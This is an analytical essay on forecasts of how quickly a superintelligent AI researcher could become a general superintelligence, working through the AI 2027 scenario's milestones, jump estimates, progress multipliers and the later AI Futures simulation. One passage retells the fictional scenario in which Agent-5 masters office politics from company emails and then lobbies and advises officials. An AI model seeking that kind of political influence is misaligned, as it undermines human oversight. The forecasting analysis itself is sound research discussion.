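# The final step from superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence

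## The milestones and what general superintelligence means

Several forecasts of rapid AI progress describe the same order of events. AI systems become very good at AI research, companies use them to build better AI systems, and some time later one of those systems is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI vastly better than the best humans at every, or virtually every, cognitive task. In these forecasts, a system that far outdoes every human at AI research, and may or may not do so at anything else, appears shortly before ASI. The final step is from that system to ASI, and some forecasters expect it to take only weeks or months. The main objection to such a short gap is that mastering law, medicine or chemistry may require data and experiments that automated AI research does not produce.

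The best-known version of the sequence is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, hands more and more of its research to its own models during 2027 and has a superintelligence by December.

### Four milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario, sets out four milestones on the path to general superintelligence. It starts by splitting AI research into two kinds of work. One is choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and the other is writing the code, launching the runs and monitoring them.

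A superhuman coder (SC) has mastered coding and running experiments. By definition, the company can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many copies of the SC as it has human researchers, and each copy finishes coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. Suppose a scientist wonders whether a model would learn faster if its hardest training examples came last. The SC writes the program, catches the bug that would have spoiled the run, and returns a graph. The scientist still has to think of the question and decide what the graph means.

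A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also does the scientist's part, matching the best human researcher in quality, with the same thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers. If it were told to make the next model learn from less data, it would pick the five ideas worth testing out of several hundred, then drop four of the five after reading the results. Forecasters call this skill research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master it later than coding, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running.

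The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is harder to picture because it is defined relative to human researchers. It is twice as far above the best human researcher as that researcher is above the median one at the same company. The distance is measured on a logarithmic scale, so doubling it means squaring the ratio between the best researcher and the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which research taste accounted for a factor of about 3.25. Squaring 3.25 gives roughly ten, so an SIAR would learn about as much from one experiment as the best human learns from ten. Eight people's answers are weak evidence for that figure, but it gives a rough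 idea of how capable an SIAR would be.

General superintelligence, the fourth milestone, applies the same doubled gap to every cognitive task and measures it against a whole profession instead of one company's staff. The system that invents training methods would also have to draft merger agreements, diagnose rare diseases and plan election campaigns, each time surpassing the best practitioner by more than that practitioner surpasses an ordinary one. In the scenario, the SC arrives in March 2027, the SAR in August, the SIAR in November and ASI in December. *The last step* is the one from SIAR to ASI, which takes about a month there.

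The definitions have shifted a little since. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the group behind the scenario, has an "automated coder" as its main coding milestone, which only has to be able to replace a company's coding staff, and its SAR no longer needs the thirtyfold speed and numbers. Its SIAR keeps the doubled distance but counts it in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population:

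*s*(SIAR) − *s*(top human) = 2 × (*s*(top human) − *s*(median human))

At a company with about 740 researchers, the best one would typically be about three standard deviations above the median. The SIAR would then be nine standard deviations above the median, a level that a normal distribution produces about once in nine billion billion people. No actual population contains such a person, so the modellers define the scale by imagining endless draws from parallel Earths. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the value of researchers' work follows a lognormal distribution, in which case counting in standard deviations is equivalent to counting in ratios.

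The sequence is still used as a forecast. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), AI Futures Project judged that real progress had run at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

### How AI research improves the researcher

A feedback loop drives the sequence. Eli Lifland, who led much of the scenario's work on timelines and takeoff, describes it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) as one in which more capable AI does research faster, and faster research yields more capable AI. If a company's researchers find a method that gets the same ability from half the computing power, the company can train a better model or run more copies of the old one on the chips it already owns. Either option gives it more or better research labour, so it finds the next method sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a better algorithm can go into the next training run almost at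 once, while a better chip takes a long time to reach mass production. Forecasters call such a loop a software intelligence explosion when it accelerates without additional hardware.

Each improvement strengthens the researchers but also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the loop accelerates progress only if the first effect outweighs the second. The loop also has delays, since an improved algorithm has no effect until somebody trains a model with it. The forecasters at AI Futures Project left this training time out of their simulation until 2026, and including it lowered the chance of very fast takeoffs.

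A weak form of the loop is already running. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate in the 2026 update was that AI roughly doubles the speed of software engineers at such companies. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees estimated a speedup of about four times, though the forecasters suspect this is too high.

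The loop rewards skill at improving AI. A company could repeat it many times without its models learning anything new about contract law or soil chemistry, so long as they kept learning about training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they track research ability because it matters most for the speed of takeoff, and they expect other abilities to improve rapidly too, "with varying levels of lag". The length of that lag determines how long the last step takes.

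### Three things that people call superintelligence

People disagree about the last step partly because they use "superintelligence" to mean different things. It can mean supremacy in AI research, as in the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), or supremacy in every cognitive task, which is how the forecasters define ASI. In much popular discussion, it means the power to change the physical world quickly, with new factories, new medicines and large numbers of robots.

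Lifland keeps the last two apart. In his summary of the scenario, an intelligence explosion takes up 2027 and an industrial explosion follows in 2028, when AI systems build robots that build more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also covers the intelligence, technology and industrial explosions under separate headings. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, makes a similar distinction. *Beyond benchmarks* (Mogensen and Stockton) reports that she expects AI to outperform the best experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer by the early 2030s, and thinks automation of physical work could follow within a year or two.

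The last step goes from supremacy in AI research to supremacy in cognitive tasks, and does not include robotics. Someone can therefore accept a short last step and still expect the physical economy to change slowly, or never to run without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI that could sustain itself without humans is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never come.

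But the physical world still matters. Designing a drug and predicting whether a bridge will stand are cognitive tasks, yet people became good at them by watching real drugs and bridges fail. Current definitions of ASI differ considerably in how strictly they limit the ways an AI can get this kind of knowledge.

### How the definition changes the size of the step

Three definitions matter most here. The April 2025 forecast gives the first, the December 2025 simulation gives a revised version, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, gives the third.

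| Definition | Whom the AI must beat | By what margin | On which tasks | Help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | The best professional in the field | Twice the distance from the median professional to the best | Every cognitive task | Unspecified |
| AI Futures Project | The best human at the job | Twice the distance from a notional median professional to the best | 95% of remote jobs in the US | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
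| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and the technology of 2010 | Reliably better, in about a tenth of the time or less | Virtually all domains of human activity | Unspecified |

The April 2025 definition of ASI covers "every" cognitive task, so read literally, one lagging profession could delay the milestone for years. The professions that lag would probably be those with little recorded data and slow feedback, which are the ones the main objection is about. Lifland has since given a looser version, "virtually all cognitive tasks", which makes the step considerably shorter for anyone who expects a few fields to lag far behind.

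The December 2025 definition replaces "every" with 95%. It defines an ASI as a system that, if it appeared today, could do 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, and do them at the superhuman margin. The definition excludes manual work, such as repairing a boiler, nursing a patient or running a gel in a laboratory, and the AI may also fail at the other 5% of remote jobs. Both exclusions make the step to general superintelligence smaller, and they remove many of the occupations in which people learn with their hands.

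Under the definition, the AI also has a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It can buy records, hire experts to explain their work, commission experiments and train itself on the results. A forecaster who uses this definition and puts ASI shortly after SIAR is therefore assuming that the AI can gather any data it lacks within three months. That seems plausible for much office work, but some data can't be collected faster by spending more. A five-year follow-up of patients takes five years, so an AI with three months would have to rely on old records or inference from them. Under this definition, the objection from missing data therefore applies only where the job requires data that takes more than three months to collect.

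The "median professional" in the December 2025 test, however, is a notional median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had they all trained for the job. The modellers chose this so that the bar would not depend on how selective a profession is. In a highly selective field such as pure mathematics, the notional median is likely to be well below the actual one. This increases the distance from median to best, and therefore the superhuman margin, which is twice that distance.

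The same simulation includes a lower milestone, top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its test uses the same 95% of remote jobs and the same three months, but doesn't require the superhuman margin. This milestone divides the last step into two parts. An SIAR, which might be a mediocre lawyer, would first have to match the best people in law and nearly every other profession, and then far surpass them. The objection about missing data applies to both parts, but reaching expert level may only require what experts already know, while going far beyond them may require observations that nobody has yet made.

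Genewein and colleagues instead compare the AI with whole organisations. Their reference group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem. They limit the group to the technology of 2010 because the humans could otherwise win by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. The AI must do better than the group and finish in about a year.

This requires less thinking than it sounds. Fifty thousand experts working for ten years supply 500,000 years of labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that OpenBrain's computing power in 2027 could run the equivalent of 50,000 AI researchers, each working at thirty times the speed of the best human, which comes to 1.5 million years of labour in a single year. On problems that require only thinking, an AI company with such a workforce might meet the definition soon after its systems became broadly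 competent. Problems that require physical trials are harder, because the human organisation has ten years to grow crops, test alloys or follow patients, and the AI has one. Slow physical feedback is therefore a bigger obstacle under this definition than under the remote-work test, unless the AI can learn so much from each trial that it needs far fewer of them. Genewein and colleagues do not forecast robotics, and they stress that ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

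The transition in the paper's title also differs from the last step. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, so they study how a broadly capable system becomes more capable. An SIAR instead starts far above human level in one field. Evidence that an AGI would soon become superhuman therefore doesn't by itself show that an SIAR would soon become generally competent.

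### Good's argument and its direction

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

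Good reasoned from general ability to design skill, which is close to a deduction. If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, it surpasses them at machine design, because machine design is one of those activities. The last step goes from design skill to general ability, and this can't be deduced in the same way, because a machine can surpass people at one intellectual activity without surpassing them at the others. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold from their definition of ASI, since one is superhuman only at Go and the other only at protein folding.

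Intelligence might still be unified enough that the direction hardly matters. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad observes that Good's claim makes most sense if one clear concept of general intelligence applies to machines. He grants this for the sake of argument and instead attacks the assumption of sustained accelerating growth. For the last step, however, this assumption about general intelligence is a central point of dispute. If one underlying quantity rises as an AI gets better at research, an SIAR is already most of the way to ASI. If ability is more like a set of separately learned skills, the SIAR may still lack most of them.

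Unlike Go, AI research produces AI, which helps the forecasters' case. A superintelligent AI researcher doesn't need to be good at law or medicine if it can build a system that is. But it would still need something to train that system on, and for some fields the necessary information may not yet be in any dataset.

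## The AI 2027 estimate of the last step

In *AI 2027*, the superintelligent AI researcher takes about a month to become superintelligent at everything else. The accompanying calculation gives a median of about two months. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach that figure by estimating that human researchers would need 95 years for the last step, then applying a speedup that averages nearly 600.

### November and December 2027

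When the last step begins in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has just deployed Agent-5 inside the company. Agent-5's predecessor worked out how its own neural network functions, rewrote much of it as readable code, and then designed Agent-5. Agent-5 exceeds the best human AI researcher by the margin that defines an SIAR, and 400,000 copies of it work together through a shared memory. OpenBrain has not explicitly trained it in other fields, but it can quickly overtake the top human experts in any of them by teaching itself from easily available materials. It already outdoes any group of people at office politics, which it learned from the company's emails and chat messages.

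In December, OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy but introduces no new model. Members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders begin to consult Agent-5 directly. At any task, it is as useful to them as the best employee anyone has ever had, working at a hundred times normal speed. It lobbies, gives political and strategic advice, and designs software products so fast that AI 2027 compares the result to the dot-com boom happening in a month. By December, Agent-5 excels at far more than AI research, mostly by using an ability to learn that it already had in November.

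The scenario's table of milestones puts ASI in December 2027, but the story is vaguer about the date. The first explicit statement that Agent-5 is far beyond top human geniuses in every field comes in the mid-2028 entry, after the Agent-5 collective has had the equivalent of a century of experience. Dating ASI by that statement makes the last step more than half a year long. The difference matters because "easily available materials" might well be enough to reach expert level in a well-documented profession, but an ASI has to be much better than the experts.

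The month also did not come directly from the calculation. Lifland told AXRP that the team did its takeoff forecast fairly late, when changing the speed of takeoff in the story would have required a lot of rewriting. The forecast helped the team space the milestones, but otherwise it serves mainly to explain their reasoning. Its median date for ASI, given a superhuman coder in March 2027, is April 2028. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text to make it more engaging, also has superintelligence arriving "by early 2028" in his blog post *Introducing AI 2027*.

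### One and a half jumps

Kokotajlo and Lifland count the step from SAR to SIAR as one jump and estimate how many such jumps separate an SIAR from an ASI. Their estimate is the sum of two gaps.

One gap arises because an SIAR is compared with one company's researchers, while an ASI is compared with a whole profession, whose median member is weaker. Call the distance from the company's median researcher to its best one *d*. An SIAR is then 2*d* above the best human. Suppose the profession's median member were only as good as the company's worst researcher, and that researcher were *d* below the company's median. The distance from median to best across the profession would be 2*d*, so an ASI would have to be 4*d* above the best human. That is 2*d* above the SIAR, or exactly one jump. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median professional is a bit better than the company's worst researcher, so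 they estimate a bit less than one jump. They add that the comparison may not hold in practice, because companies that hire selectively have no very weak researchers.

The other gap is between being superhuman at AI research and being superhuman at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate it at about half a jump. They argue that once an AI is extremely good at AI research, "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains". It would therefore not have to become much more capable to cover every field, especially if its developers had trained it in environments designed to teach general skills. Half a jump equals *d*, the difference in ability between the median researcher and the best one at a single company.

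The estimate allows little for all the rest of human intellectual work, and the argument for it is one sentence long. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, an April 2025 critique of the forecast, one reader called the step "under-argued" given how much the conclusion depends on it. One of the forecasters replied with two reasons. First, an AI that is superhuman at long projects in varied situations must have skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, that should carry over fairly well. Second, an AI that can learn from much less data than a human needs could pick up the knowledge for a new task very quickly. The forecaster agreed that the supplement had not justified the point thoroughly and said the team had not got around to it.

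The half jump represents additional general ability, which the company gets from more research on algorithms. The calculation has no separate term for obtaining a hospital's records or running a chemist's experiments. A reader who thinks medicine and chemistry require such things could account for them only by making the half jump larger.

The forecast puts the two gaps at 1.25 jumps in total, which implies about 0.75 for the change of yardstick. Kokotajlo and Lifland then raise the total to 1.5 to allow for a change in the returns to research. They write that they expect these returns to be increasing, but they almost certainly meant "decreasing", because increasing returns would make the step shorter and they say elsewhere that returns fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

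### From jumps to years of human research

The next stage converts 1.5 jumps into human-only time, which is how long the step would take if human researchers did all the work and neither their number nor their computing power grew. Human-only time is therefore not a prediction of how long AI progress would take in a world without automated research, where companies would keep buying chips and hiring people.

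The forecast assumes that each doubling of the total research people have ever done on AI algorithms improves AI's own research ability by the same factor. Returns therefore diminish, and each successive improvement of that size takes more research and more years than the last.

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, the field has accumulated about ten years of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI can do the job of the company's median researcher. Human researchers need another five years to reach an SAR, which brings the total to 15, an increase by a factor of 1.5. The distance from SAR to SIAR is twice as great, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, or 2.25 overall. It rises from 15 to about 34, so the step takes 19 human-only years.

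The same rule covers the last step. If *S* is the research accumulated by the time of the SIAR and *j* is the number of jumps still to go, the human-only time is:

*H* = *S* × (2.25^*j* − 1)

With *S* = 33.75 and *j* = 1.5, the total has to grow by a factor of 3.375, to about 114 years. Subtracting the 34 years already accumulated leaves about 80. The published median is 95 years because Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a simulation that draws the inputs from wide probability distributions, and the median result differs from the result calculated from the median inputs.

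The half jump for generality, which extends the AI's supremacy to every other field, takes about 17 human-only years if the researchers make this jump first. If they make it last, after another full jump, it takes about 38, because by then they have used up more of the easier discoveries. The unadjusted total of 1.25 jumps would take 59 years. The late adjustment to 1.5 jumps adds about 21 years, which is more than the half jump for generality takes when it comes first.

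All these figures depend heavily on the five-year gap between the median researcher and the SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider a ten-year gap. In that case, the accumulated research doubles over the gap, each full jump multiplies it by four, and the step from SAR to SIAR takes 60 human-only years instead of 19. The step from SIAR to ASI then takes 560 human-only years instead of 80.

The two cases correspond to different values of *r*, the number of times that AI's research ability doubles when accumulated research doubles once. The five-year case implies an *r* of about 4, and the ten-year case about 2.3. Tom Davidson, whose earlier takeoff model uses the same kind of diminishing returns, had a best guess of 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. With an *r* of 1.2, the same arithmetic gives around 30,000 human-only years for the last step. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that Davidson's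 method yields values that are too low. It mostly measures how much less compute is needed to match an old level of performance, which in their view undercounts abilities that older methods could never have reached with any amount of compute. They also say that such abilities are harder to measure, so a good deal of the disagreement rests on intuition.

### From years to weeks

Kokotajlo and Lifland convert human-only time to calendar time using the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI doing research than with humans alone. With a multiplier of 250, a company makes 250 human-only years of progress in one calendar year. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so it is much lower than the AI's thinking speed multiplied by the number of copies.

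Lifland told AXRP that dividing the time humans alone would need by the AI multiplier already accounts for discoveries getting harder. The human-only time includes the growing difficulty of the remaining problems, and the multiplier compares AI with human researchers who face those same problems.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the SIAR a multiplier of 250 and the ASI a multiplier of 2,000. In between, the multiplier rises exponentially as the work gets done. When the company has completed a fraction *u* of the human-only work, the multiplier is *m*₀ × (*m*₁/*m*₀)^*u*, where *m*₀ is the starting value and *m*₁ the final one. Adding up the calendar time for every small slice of the work gives:

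*T* = (*H*/*m*₀) × (1 − *m*₀/*m*₁) / ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

For *H* = 95, *H*/250 is 0.38. Multiplying this by 1 − 250/2,000, or 0.875, and dividing by the natural logarithm of 2,000/250, about 2.08, gives 0.16 years, or 58 days, which is the published median for the last step. During that time, research runs on average about 594 times as fast as it would with humans alone.

In the worked example, which uses the forecast's central assumptions and sets *H* at 80 years, the last step takes 49 days. The half jump for generality, in which the SIAR masters the rest of human cognitive work, takes about 20 of those days if it comes first and about 12 if it comes last. It involves more than twice as many years of human work if it comes last, but the multiplier has by then risen by a larger factor.

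### Where 250 and 2,000 come from

Both multipliers build on an estimate of 25 for the SAR. To get it, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine that every researcher at the company works thirty times as fast. The company has no more chips, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. From small informal polls of researchers, they estimate that this would leave 22% of the thirtyfold speedup, a factor of about 7. (The formula in their footnote gives 26%, which makes little difference.) They multiply by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. They then reduce the result because copies of one system share the same blind spots, which gives a median of 26.

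A second method gives a multiplier of 24. It starts from a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who imagined thirty AI copies of each colleague working at thirty times normal speed. A third method lists every way an SAR could save time and multiplies the savings together, which gives 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected that result because it felt too high, and the two lower estimates agreed with each other. But the five employees also gave higher estimates when they worked factor by factor. Their direct estimates of the speedup averaged about 5, while their factors multiplied to about 14, so the size of the multiplier evidently depends on how the question is asked.

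The step from 25 to 250 is based on the survey of eight friends. Squaring their median figure for research taste gives an SIAR about ten times the taste of the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat taste as a direct multiplier of progress, because a researcher who learns ten times as much from each experiment can advance ten times as fast on the same chips.

Squaring the survey figure assumes that the advantage keeps growing at the same rate well beyond the best living human. Kokotajlo and Lifland support this by noting that research taste varies widely among people and shows no sign of levelling off near the top. They speculate that if there were a thousand Earths, or a million, somebody on one of them might have ten times the taste of the best researcher alive. AI developers could also try sizes, learning algorithms and architectures that no human brain has. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect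 that better choice of experiments alone could provide a further factor of at least a thousand. Their argument makes it unlikely that the best current researcher is exactly at the ceiling, but it doesn't show how much higher the ceiling is, and they call their reasoning here highly speculative.

For the ASI, the AI 2027 estimate extends the pattern by another 1.25 jumps. A full jump multiplies research speed by ten, so 1.25 jumps would multiply it by about 18 and bring the multiplier to roughly 4,400. The estimate reduces the factor from 18 to 8, again to allow for falling returns, and arrives at 2,000. The two adjustments for falling returns both lengthen the last step. Without them, the formula gives 28 days instead of 49, and the shorter figure happens to be close to the month in the story.

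This extension also treats the half jump for generality as a gain in research speed. This fits the idea that an AI becomes general by becoming more capable overall, since such an AI would also do better research. If an AI instead became general by studying law and medicine, there would be no obvious reason for its AI research to speed up.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Kokotajlo and Lifland put 80% of their probability on human-only times between 2.4 years and 1,000,000 years. In calendar time, that range is 0.01 years (about four days) to more than a century, which is a factor of at least ten thousand. By comparison, *AI 2027* allows that progress over the whole of 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

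The range is so wide because the number of jumps is an exponent in the formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of 0.3 to 7.5 jumps. If the other inputs keep their central values, 0.3 jumps take about nine human-only years and 7.5 jumps take about 15,000. Even with the multipliers unchanged, the actual time then ranges from less than a week to about 25 years. They think their upper figure of a million years is probably too high, but they consider it conceivable because, without new hardware, software improvements might slow dramatically before AI reached superintelligence.

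The ranges leave out uncertainty about the multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland ran out of time to model, so the simulation treats 250 and 2,000 as fixed. Yet the two methods they trusted for estimating the SAR's multiplier gave 90% ranges of 8 to 139 and 5 to 112. The later multipliers build on that number, and calendar time is inversely proportional to them. If the SAR's multiplier were 8 instead of 25, and the others fell in proportion, the last step would take about six months. If it were 139, and the others rose in proportion, the step would take ten days.

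Lifland considers the human-only years the weakest part of the method. He told AXRP that it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the values, and Lifland roughly extrapolated from those to further milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland also raise a conceptual problem with the last step. Human civilisation might never make some of the discoveries a superintelligence would make, however long it had. For those discoveries, the human-only time and the multiplier would both be infinite, and the forecasters say they aren't sure how to handle this.

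*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* praises the model as forthright and thorough, but argues that its conclusion deserves much less confidence than any one of its assumptions. Most of the guesses build on earlier ones, so errors carry forward, and few are checked by a second method. The critique's main example is the passage on the last step, because the split into two gaps and the size of each gap are guesses. This is fair, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say much the same in a disclaimer added in December 2025, when AI Futures Project replaced the calculation with the simulation described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). They defend the estimate by arguing that nobody has enough evidence to forecast takeoff without relying on judgment. That justifies making an estimate, but a median of 0.16 years is not informative when the range around it runs from days to more than a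 century.

### A long step at high speed

The calculation is rough, but it shows which assumption produces its answer. Human-only time and calendar time move in opposite directions over the three steps that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast.

| Step | Human-only time, median | Progress multiplier, start to end | Calendar time, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
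| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The last step involves about five times as much human work as the one before it but takes about half as long. Adding medians is not strictly valid, but as a rough guide, the last step accounts for four fifths of the work between superhuman coder and ASI and about a fifth of the time. It would take nearly four years if research stayed at the SAR's multiplier of 25, and 19 years at the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5.

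The outside forecasts in the supplement also suggest that people disagree mainly about the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked four professional forecasters at FutureSearch for estimates. The group's combined estimate for the step from SC to SAR was 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 in the main forecast. Three of the four also estimated the step from SAR to SIAR, assuming that the SAR arrives in 2027. They thought this step involved less human-only work than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, 11.5 years instead of 19, but would take one year instead of 0.3. These figures suggest an average multiplier of about 12, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's imply about 64. FutureSearch's published estimates do not cover the last step. If the multiplier there were lower in the same proportion, 95 years of human-only work would take about eleven months.

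The size of the half jump allowed for generality matters less by comparison. With the multipliers held at their published values, it would have to grow to nearly three jumps before the last step took a full year. A reader who is unconvinced by the argument about transfer could therefore make the gap several times larger and still get a step of a few months.

This estimate only works if the multiplier applies to the work of becoming general, and the evidence behind the figures of 250 and 2,000 doesn't show whether it does. The people whom Kokotajlo and Lifland polled and surveyed gave estimates for AI research, where progress depends on code, chips and well-chosen experiments, not for how much faster an AI could master oncology or contract law. If the half jump consists of better algorithms, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, a company could plausibly do that work hundreds of times faster than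 humans would. But a higher multiplier for AI research won't shorten any part that consists of waiting for patients, courts or laboratory tests.

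## The simulation model that replaced the AI 2027 estimate

The AI 2027 estimate used fixed guesses for the speed of research at each milestone. In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced them with a simulation that continually recalculates that speed from the abilities of the AI doing the research. In the median case, better research taste no longer makes progress accelerate by itself, which removes the strongest reason to expect a very short final step. The simulation still relies on the assumption that general ability follows from research ability.

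### How the simulation works

The main quantity in the simulation is effective compute, the computing power used to train the leading model multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If better software halves the number of chips needed for the same ability, effective compute doubles.

Effective compute determines how good the AI is at coding and how good its research taste is. Coding ability and the supply of chips together set how many experiments the company can run. Research taste sets how much it learns from each one:

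*research effort* = *research taste* × *experiment throughput*

Research effort adds to a stock of research, which makes software more efficient, though with diminishing returns, as in the earlier estimate. More efficient software raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

Taste matters more than coding in the later stages. Lifland told AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about fifteenfold in the simulation, because the company would still have a fixed number of chips and would be no better at deciding what to run on them. That limit is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 2 to 201. Better taste makes every chip more productive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat taste and coding as separate skills, so its forecasts stop at the automation of AI research.

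### Standard deviations beyond the human range

At a company with 1,000 researchers, the best one is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is three times as far above the median, which would be about 9.7 standard deviations. The model instead uses the 99.9th percentile as its top researcher, which is 3.1 standard deviations above the median. This puts the SIAR at 9.3 and makes it nearly fifty times less rare.

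Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a way to picture such a distance. In a profession of two million people, someone three standard deviations above the median ranks about 2,700th, someone four above ranks 63rd, and someone five above would be slightly better than the best person in the field. Ranks can't describe improvements beyond that point, so Redwood Research suggests measuring them from the best person and comparing each to an equally large improvement from the median. By this measure, an SIAR is above the best researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best one.

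In the simulation, these distances correspond to differences in how much a researcher learns. The top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from the same experiments as the median researcher, and every further 3.1 standard deviations multiply the value by 3.7 again. An SIAR is therefore about 51 times as good as the median researcher and 14 times as good as the top one. With the 9.7 figure, it would be about 60 times as good as the median. The choice of convention changes this ratio much less than it changes the rarity, so the ratio is a better guide to what an SIAR is.

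But it is still an extrapolation. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one reader said they had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas fifty times as good. The forecasters replied with a survey of twelve people. The answers implied that taste rises by about the same factor per standard deviation near the top of the human range as across the upper half. This modestly supports the rule within the human range, but two thirds of the distance to an SIAR lies outside that range. The simulation also caps taste, so the gains shrink somewhat as the AI approaches the cap.

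### From research taste to everything else

The simulation contains no lawyers, doctors or chemists. The modellers get from research taste to general ability by a conversion that they call "very rough", and it works like this:

1. They calculate the AI's research taste, in standard deviations above the median researcher, as a slope multiplied by the logarithm of effective compute, plus a constant.
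2. They compare the result with the taste of the best human researcher, which a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to match.
3. They measure how far the AI has risen beyond that level, using the distance from the median researcher to the best one as the unit. Two units make an SIAR.
4. They choose a number of units above the SAR at which the AI counts as a TED-AI, the equal of top experts in nearly every field. ASI comes further up the same scale.

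In the simulation, an AI becomes as good as the best oncologists when its taste in AI experiments passes a certain level. Evidence about oncology can affect the calculation only through the choice of that level. The half jump for generality in the AI 2027 estimate rests on the same idea, with one jump equal to two of these units.

The choice matters more than it did before, because additional progress takes longer when research accelerates less. In the old estimate, research became so fast that even a much larger allowance for generality would have added only months. In the new model, the threshold for TED-AI is among the settings that can stretch the time from automated coder to ASI beyond six and a half years, according to a summary of the sensitivity analysis in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

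Whether TED-AI comes before or after the SIAR also depends on this threshold. An SIAR is two units above the SAR, so TED-AI comes first if its threshold is lower than two units and second if it is higher. AI Futures Project lists TED-AI after the SIAR and before ASI, but the definitions don't require that order. An AI could match the best people in every profession while its research taste was only slightly superhuman.

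The forecasters wanted a milestone like this because people use "AGI" in too many ways. They have largely dropped the term in favour of more precise ones, and they plot TED-AI when they chart how their AGI forecasts have changed. To meet the definition of TED-AI, a system must also be able to do any tenth of the required remote jobs using half of the computing power available for AI in the United States, but it need not do all of the jobs at once.

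*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* says TED-AI probably ranks above the SAR, because a TED-AI must have no remaining weaknesses relative to humans, even ones like poor vision that might not stop it from doing AI research. It also raises a difficulty with the definition, because many jobs depend on detailed experience that an AI won't have by default, such as the experience of engineers deep in the AI chip supply chain. AI Futures Project's definition allows three months of preparation, but the simulation doesn't model how the AI would use that time to gain such experience.

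### Why progress no longer accelerates by default

Whether research taste can drive an accelerating loop depends on two numbers. The first, *m*, is how many times taste doubles when software efficiency doubles once. The second, *β*, is how many times the research stock has to double for software efficiency to double once. If *m* is larger than *β*, each improvement in taste more than offsets the extra difficulty of the next one, and progress accelerates. Otherwise it slows down.

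The median values in December 2025 were about 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for *β*. For taste to double, the research stock then has to grow by a factor of 2^(0.315/0.248), or about 2.4. Research goes twice as fast after the doubling, so the next doubling takes 2.4 divided by 2, or 1.2 times as long. In general, the length of each doubling relative to the one before is:

*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

AI 2027 had a *b* of about 0.7, which means that each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the last. In the new model, the median is 20% more time. But successive doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027. That 17% rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, partly because assumptions that make AI improve quickly before that milestone also make it improve quickly afterwards.

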